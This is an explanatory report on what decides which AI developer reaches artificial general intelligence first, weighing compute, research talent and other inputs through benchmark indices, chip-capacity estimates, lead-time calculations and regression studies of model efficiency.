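# Factors that determine which AI developer first reaches artificial general intelligence

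## What it means to reach AGI first, and what a developer needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and the governments behind them, especially those of the United States and China, have an interest in the result. Some observers think computing power will decide which developer succeeds first, while others point to research talent or data. Still others think a reputation for benevolence will decide it, because it attracts recruits and customers and makes governments willing to let the work continue.

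Five American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, whose Grok models many trackers still list under xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Governments also matter, mainly because they can fund a company's work, restrict it or take it over. The leader on public rankings changes quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI then claimed new highs on several tests in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

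### Which system counts as AGI

Which developer counts as the first to reach AGI could depend on the definition used. OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of aims, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. To qualify, a system must outperform humans at most paid work without a human directing each step.

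*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, on which most modern intelligence tests draw, to divide cognition into ten areas worth ten points each, and tests systems on all of them. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, finds that this definition fails to specify whether a system must act on its own or may only answer when prompted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, sets a higher bar in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, requiring a system to be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

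These tests are hard to rank by difficulty. A model might do most office work well and still score zero on long-term memory, so it could pass OpenAI's test and fail that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Some writers prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. This term depends on the AI's effects rather than its abilities, and those effects may take years to appear.

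When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and that he now thought of it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He had said the same in March, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out, and both times his company stood to sell more chips. Brockman shared Huang's post and remarked that the model in question might be "this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).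 Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of such claims, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. On Marcus's own ten-point definition, Astra met one or two of the points.

The test results didn't settle whether Astra was AGI. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models compete on equal terms. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said that even the higher score didn't prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete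 a multi-step business workflow. That score is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most valuable work, though no single benchmark is a representative sample of work in general.

Even if Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI may not have been first. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, scored Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, although Fable 5.1 had led by 66 points to 61 when Astra came out. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes how the gap shrank to two points and then to nothing within about a week. Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index. Fable 5.1 was stronger on knowledge and scientific computing, and Astra on software work and workflow automation. If Astra was AGI, whether a rival's model had already reached AGI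 depends on which abilities count most in the definition.

### What the public does not see

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, it could still be unclear who reached it first, because a system exists inside a company before the public hears of it. In his essay on secrecy, Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it. He gives no data for this, but he gives reasons to expect the gap to widen around AGI. A company's leaders would fear that an announcement would bring a public backlash, a harder race from competitors and an order to stop, and they could continue automated research while few people knew. He says he would be wrong if AGI needed training on millions of live customer interactions, because nobody could hide that.

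Outsiders occasionally learn about unreleased models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. For a time, then, the company had a newer Astra model than its customers did.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that several of the leading companies were within a year of one another, and more likely a few months apart. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is about as long as that gap. If his guess is anywhere near right, the order in which companies release their models is weak evidence of the order in which they built them. The first company to build AGI could easily be different from the first to announce it, and a state with spies in both might know which built it first before the public did.

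### Why the order might matter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason for caring who reaches AGI first. The first developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to dominate the world. The argument depends on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. The first developer to achieve this can use its system to help build the next one, and if progress then becomes fast enough, a lead of a few months grows into a gap that no follower can close in time. If progress were slower, Bostrom argued, several projects would reach the same point close together and none would dominate.

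People who doubt that being first matters mostly doubt that a leader could turn its lead into power quickly enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A leader whose methods are available to everyone within months has little time to turn them into power. There may also be no clear point at which a developer reaches AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, says the company's earlier framework treated intelligence as continuous and many-sided, with a series of stages. Under that framework, a developer can lead in some abilities and trail in others, much as Fable 5.1 and Astra did in September.

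Kokotajlo expects a handful of company leaders and White House officials to share control of the first AGI, and he thinks they could have unprecedented power over everyone else. He once believed the remedy was to make sure that good people built it first, but he dropped that view because he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

### How the inputs combine

A developer turns money into capability in two steps. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the price of hardware determines how many calculations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much capability those calculations produce. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Also according to that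 page, the AI revenue of China's six leading firms is about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which limits how much the Chinese firms can fund from sales.

Developers also use money to hire researchers, who raise the efficiency. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which require compute. They also need data, both to train models and to check whether a change has helped. Because these inputs depend on one another, a developer short of one can't always make up for it with more of another.

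Unlike the other things a developer needs, permission is something it may hardly notice until somebody withdraws it. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and took first place in Epoch AI's general ranking. Soon afterwards, Anthropic suspended access to it and the related model Claude Mythos 5 after a directive from the US government, ProPakistani reported. The suspension kept customers from using existing models, but an order against training would also affect the next model.

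Researchers often combine the technical inputs into one quantity, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains it as the extra training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance if methods had not improved. A model has four times GPT-4's effective compute if matching its performance with GPT-4's methods would take four times GPT-4's training compute. The definition depends on the chosen measure of performance, and algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure.

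Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the efficiency of reaching the level of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, doubled every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six a year for recent language models. They first measured how much capability rises when only compute grows, using Meta's Llama models, which come in families trained by one recipe at several sizes. They then credited any further gains in frontier models to better methods. Only three families had enough data, and capability rose with compute at such different rates in each that the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Developers also differ at any one time, by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for a given capability, according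 to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026).

### Turning an advantage into months

Effective compute makes it possible to express an advantage as lead time, the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Let the leader have r times the follower's effective compute, and let the follower's grow by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has multiplied its effective compute by g to the power t, and it draws level with where the leader stands today when that equals r. Hence

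lead time in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

Suppose a developer called Northgate has three times the compute of its rival Southgate, but Southgate gets twice as much out of each chip. Northgate's effective compute is 3 × 1 = 3 and Southgate's is 1 × 2 = 2, so r is 1.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Northgate's lead is ln(1.5)/ln(10) = 0.18 years, or about two months. The lead would be 5.7 months if their methods were equally good, but Southgate's better methods shorten it by 3.6 months.

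Small changes in the scenario change that figure considerably. If an engineer leaves Southgate and takes its methods to Northgate, Northgate's lead goes back up to 5.7 months. If a regulator stops Northgate for nine weeks while Southgate continues, Northgate loses its lead. If Southgate grows twelvefold a year and Northgate tenfold, Southgate catches up after 2.2 years. The developer ahead today is therefore more likely to reach AGI first if AGI is near, while the faster-growing developer is more likely to do so if AGI is distant.

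The formula is also relevant to Bostrom's argument. If AI systems took over research and raised growth to a hundredfold a year at both companies, Northgate's advantage would put it only a month ahead. When all developers speed up together, faster progress shortens the leader's head start. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader has to speed up before its rivals do, so that r grows.

Nobody outside the companies can observe effective compute directly, so outsiders compare finished models. A single benchmark is a poor tool for this, since models typically go from failing it to nearly perfect scores within one to three years, by Epoch AI's count, after which it can't tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round the problem by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope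 α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope says how sharply scores rise around that point. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, and two models become comparable even if they never sat the same test. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

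The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one can convert a gap in points into a rough gap in time. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag by four months and by an average of eight points, but at 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The conversion is imprecise because scores jump when new models are released, so the result depends on which dates one compares.

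Differences of a point or two mean very little. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. Published scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model with every new result. Developers can train with the benchmarks in mind, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more than others, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models were better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Google DeepMind, one of the competing developers, funded that paper and supplied two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch AI, which says it runs the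 index independently. The index does not define a score that counts as AGI, and it does not cover models that companies keep to themselves.

People who think compute matters most expect methods to spread between companies while chips stay with whoever could afford them, so the developer with the most chips wins. Those who emphasize talent think a few researchers find the methods that get more out of each chip, and that the developer with those researchers can beat a richer rival. Those who emphasize data argue that everyone can buy similar chips and read the same papers, but only some developers have the records of human work and the user feedback that models still need to learn from. A fourth view is that the developer people trust to use AGI for the general good will attract the best recruits and the most customers, and will still be allowed to continue when others no longer are.

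## The case that compute decides

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation had eventually beaten methods into which researchers built their own knowledge. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, while many researchers had hoped to win by encoding how strong players think. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers' insights helped in the short run but later held their programs back.

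Sutton was comparing methods, and every leading developer has already taken his advice by training large neural networks on as many chips as it can get. His lesson therefore helps predict which of them will reach AGI first only if methods spread between companies more easily than chips do and the gaps in compute are large enough to matter.

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) defends both claims and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with so much less compute runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. To keep up, it has to get more out of each chip than its rivals, by inventing better methods, copying theirs or training on the outputs of their models.

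The author judges each of these by whether it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. A new method that doubles what everybody gets from a chip leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. The author thinks invention doesn't favour the poorer developer, because finding new methods takes experiments, which use most of the compute that developers spend on research. Some inventions also help more at larger scale, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Either side can copy the other, and even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. Only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly favours the poorer side, and the author guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

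The author admits that the evidence is limited and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could upset the conclusion. The essay's notes also include a case that fits the conclusion poorly. DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

"Any new capability breakthrough probably came from throwing more compute at it," wrote Peter Gostev of Arena AI, a company that ranks models, in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Company budgets offer some support for this view. Compute made up 54% to 62% of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the only three companies for which Epoch AI had enough data, according to its *Compute accounts for the majority of expenses of AI companies* (2026). Staff made up less than 25%, despite some of the highest salaries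 in the technology industry. These figures show that the companies have to spend heavily on compute, but they don't show which purchases put a company ahead of rivals that are buying the same things.

### What 809 models show

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's methods. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* they collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted one equation to all of them:

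ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which the researchers used because scores flatten as they approach 0 or 100%. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The period term captures improvements in methods across the whole field, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company, its "secret sauce". The remainder covers what is specific to a single model.

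The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. Any other term can be converted to an equivalent multiple of compute by dividing it by β and raising 10 to the result. The term for the latest period is 0.69, and 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. By late 2024, methods shared across the field had therefore made each unit of compute as effective as about 7.5 units in early 2023.

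Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14–18%, depending on whether the sample includes small developers, and nearly half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. One company can train both an efficient model and a very inefficient one within the same period.

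At the frontier, by contrast, compute accounts for most of a model's performance. The researchers compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared methods added 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while factors specific to the model subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The researchers also analyzed each model's performance level, rather than the change between them, and attributed 77% to compute for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Their headline figure of 80–90% comes from these two results.

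These results are consistent because the difference in compute varied between comparisons. On the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 had roughly 5,000 times the training compute of Llama 2, and the researchers measured no advantage in method close to that size. Two models of similar size differ little in compute, so efficiency accounts for most of the gap between them. This is also why the effect of companies' secret methods was clearest in small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

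The frontier result explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but it is less useful for predicting who reaches AGI first. It doesn't explain why one company was ahead of another on a given day, since the leading companies were all scaling up together. By the paper's equation, having 50% more compute than a rival would raise a score of 80% to 82%, while a 41-fold advantage in efficiency would raise it to about 93%. Mertens and his colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. That may well be true of a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips, but their data give much less reason to expect the richest of several rich companies to win.

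### Who uses the chips and who owns them

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity of five American developers, which made it clearer how close the rich companies are to one another. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Epoch AI (2026) converts chips to H100s by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. These are theoretical speeds, and real workloads can run faster or slower.

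The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column applies the lead-time formula to the central estimates, assuming compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's roughly did in both 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
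| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 9.0 |

The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales to estimate which chip models OpenAI had. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

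The Anthropic figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but reported spending makes the gap look even larger. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion. If chips were proportional to that spending, OpenAI's lead would be seven and a half months instead of three. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that it pays less for the Amazon and Google chips it rents. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and everything else.

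Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly what Meta's AI laboratory uses. That count excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

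OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google owns three times as much compute as Google DeepMind uses, because about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business and some of the rest goes to products such as recommendation systems. Anthropic is one of the cloud customers, so Google supplies chips to a direct competitor of Google DeepMind. In principle, Google could stop supplying them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's installed and running compute at about 4 million H100-equivalents. If Google DeepMind had all of it, its lead over OpenAI would be about seven months. Google would have to turn away its cloud customers and take compute from its other products, so its ownership is better understood as a reserve it could draw on if it came to believe AGI was close.

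A developer can own compute that a competitor uses. SpaceX built the Colossus data centres in Memphis to train Grok, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity on 30 September 2026, but that total includes what it rents out. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, nearly as much as it spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Renting lets a developer add compute faster than it can build it, but a competitor that owns some of that compute may be able to take it back within a few months.

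Epoch AI has not published chip counts for any date after December 2025, but later figures for power and spending suggest that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has been shrinking. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If their chip counts grew at those rates from December 2025, Anthropic would catch up around the spring of 2027. Some forecasters expected this sooner, with both companies reaching 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. However, spending may overstate Anthropic's progress, because the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices when demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*.

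In September, OpenAI still had larger plans for later years than Anthropic. It had told investors it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, while Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese news report based on an analysis by The Information. Anthropic has since disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Only about $70 billion is due within twelve months, and delays in construction or grid connections could hold up the rest.

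### How many months a compute lead is worth

The central estimate of OpenAI's compute is 1.46 times that of Anthropic's. With compute quadrupling each year, OpenAI's lead is ln(1.46)/ln(4), or 0.27 years, about three months. The uncertainty in the estimates is larger than the lead. If OpenAI were at the bottom of its range and Anthropic at the top, Anthropic would be almost three months ahead, and in the opposite case OpenAI would lead by about eight months. A tenfold edge, like the one in Epoch AI's essay, would give a lead of ln(10)/ln(4) years, or about 20 months. A failed training run or a delayed data centre could erase a three-month lead but not a 20-month one.

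These calculations include only chips, and better methods shared by both sides would shorten the lead further. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and his colleagues found in shared methods is about threefold a year. If chips also quadrupled each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would then be under two months, and a tenfold advantage would amount to a lead of about eleven months.

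Even eleven months is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese developers with far less compute. If effective compute grows between four- and twelvefold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 to 2.3 times. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to get four to six times as much out of each one to stay that close. That is roughly the advantage Epoch AI expected in its essay from training on rivals' outputs, though benchmark scores may overstate the followers' abilities, and these developers don't all have exactly a tenth of the leader's compute. The lag supports the essay's claim that poorer developers fall behind, but it also shows that chip counts greatly overstate the gap.

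A lead in compute would last longer if compute grew more slowly. At the end of 2025 the five American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI's May article, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would use about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). At that rate OpenAI's edge over Anthropic would amount to a five-month lead, and a tenfold edge to a lead of two and a half years. A chip shortage would therefore make the compute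 view more accurate, unless methods started improving faster to compensate.

### Problems with the evidence

The strongest statistical evidence for the compute view is also getting old. The MIT data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have dominated the frontier since then. The researchers excluded ten such models because they couldn't measure the compute used in answering. With those ten included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

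Most of the results also rest on one multiple-choice test, and AGI will require much more than answering exam questions. The researchers repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute's share at the frontier was 73–75%, somewhat lower than on MMLU-Pro, and the spread in efficiency between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Methods seem to matter more for skills that developers target. The same could be true of software engineering and AI research, the skills most likely to speed up the race.

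The compute figures for closed models are a more serious weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. If whoever made the estimates inferred a model's size partly from its performance, some of the link between compute and performance would be circular. The researchers still found that compute dominated at the frontier after dropping all 16 models, but this removed many of the models that set the frontier. Even if GPT-4.5 took only a tenth of the estimated compute, a rough calculation shows that compute's contribution to the improvement over Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the total gain of 2.5.

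The slope may matter more than the guesses. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At the lower figure, compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 gain, or roughly 70%. The lower figure is less certain than the full-sample one because it comes from only 61 models, but those models are the closest to the ones competing for AGI.

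GPT-5 seems to be a direct counterexample to the compute view. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI has not published a figure for either. Supporters of the compute view can reply that the final training run is only a small part of the compute a developer uses. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and its total compute more than quadrupled in the year GPT-5 came out. On this account, OpenAI used its extra chips to find a better training method, then needed fewer of them for the final run. The MIT results fit that explanation, since they show that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient, which left room for a smaller model to catch up. The reply is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about training runs to one about a developer's total research compute, for which outsiders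 have much worse data.

The order of the companies in 2026 is also hard to explain by number of chips alone. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but took first place in Epoch AI's general ranking in June. How each company uses its chips may be part of the explanation. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between serving them and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Applying those shares to the December estimates gives OpenAI about 0.87 million H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic 0.79 million, a difference worth less than a month. The shares come from different years, so the result is rough, but it suggests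 that the two companies had nearly equal amounts of the compute that most affects their next models.

The compute view can explain why the leading companies are all rich, but it can't by itself explain why Meta isn't one of them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory has 84% as much compute as Anthropic. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model, and judges that the spending isn't bringing three of them success. It argues that Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, because of dysfunction and turnover among its leaders.

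### Whether compute brings success or success brings compute

If the developer with the most chips has the best model, the chips might have produced the model, or an earlier good model might have attracted the customers and investors who paid for the chips. The MIT regression can't separate these two explanations. Its developer terms account for one company being consistently better than another, but if a company improves over time and buys more chips as it does, the regression will overstate the effect of compute.

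The two effects probably feed each other. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats an industry joke that developers sell access to their models mainly to convince investors to pay for training bigger ones. But the revenue is now large enough to matter by itself. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the following quarter.

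Anthropic's finances somewhat support the idea that commercial success comes before compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. By September its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, well above OpenAI's, although OpenAI had probably had more chips throughout 2025. Anthropic sought expensive short-term capacity only afterwards, when customers wanted more than it could serve. If compute had been the main cause of commercial success, OpenAI should have pulled ahead instead.

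The timing of Anthropic's orders supports the opposite view. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it must have ordered much of its early-2026 compute when its revenue was a small fraction of the later figure. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was still below $10 billion, it announced a $50 billion data-centre plan with the cloud company Fluidstack. Investors and suppliers were paying for chips because they expected Anthropic to succeed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of capital is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. Anthropic was also never poor by the standards of the field. It overtook a company with about one and a half times its compute, which is much easier than overtaking one with ten times as much.

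Meta provides a rough test of whether chips are enough by themselves, because its advertising business pays for its chips whether or not its AI models succeed. The result so far counts against the view that compute decides, but it isn't conclusive. Meta moved heavily toward frontier AI only in late 2025, and a developer needs time to turn new chips into better models.

Success and compute could become much more closely linked as AGI approaches. Patel estimates that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip would be worth over $250,000 a year in rent, about 15 times the current rate. The first developer with such a system could earn more from each chip than its rivals, so it could afford to outbid them for new ones. Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. One customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg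 reported that the customer was Anthropic, which was renting data centres that SpaceX's own AI company could have used to train Grok.

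## The case that research talent decides

Chip counts leave much of the ranking of AI developers unexplained. Meta's laboratory has almost as much compute as Anthropic but weaker models, and Mertens and his colleagues found that compute efficiency varied 41-fold across models. People who think talent decides attribute these differences to the researchers. They believe that only perhaps a few hundred people know how to build a frontier model, and that the developer with the best of them will reach AGI first.

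Part of the skill is choosing experiments. No developer can afford to test every idea at full size, so researchers try ideas on small models and judge which results will hold in a model thousands of times larger. They also have to keep very large training runs going. If a run on tens of thousands of chips goes wrong, the chips sit idle while somebody works out whether the data, the code or the hardware is at fault. People learn most of this by doing it, and little of it appears in papers.

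Researchers occasionally find a method that changes what developers can do with compute. Before the transformer, language models mostly read text one word at a time, so extra chips did little to speed up training. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, processes all the words of a passage at once, so a developer can spread the work over thousands of chips. Reasoning models added another use for compute, which is learning from practice as well as from text. The developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it attempt each one many times, and adjusts it toward whatever led to correct answers.

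### The return to an age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which does research and sells nothing. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". During the scaling age, companies could put more data and compute into a known recipe and count on getting a better model. But data is finite, and Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thinks the most fundamental weakness of models is that they generalize far worse than people. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt.

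Some new ideas would help a poorer developer more than others. Sutskever's example is the value function. In the usual form of reasoning training, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A value function estimates along the way whether the attempt is going well, much as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad before the game ends. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but says a developer could get the same results more slowly without it, so a richer rival could make up for lacking it by using more chips. But if existing methods can't make models learn as well as people at any scale, more chips would not make up for lacking a method that can. The case for talent is strongest for discoveries like this, and nobody knows whether AGI requires one.

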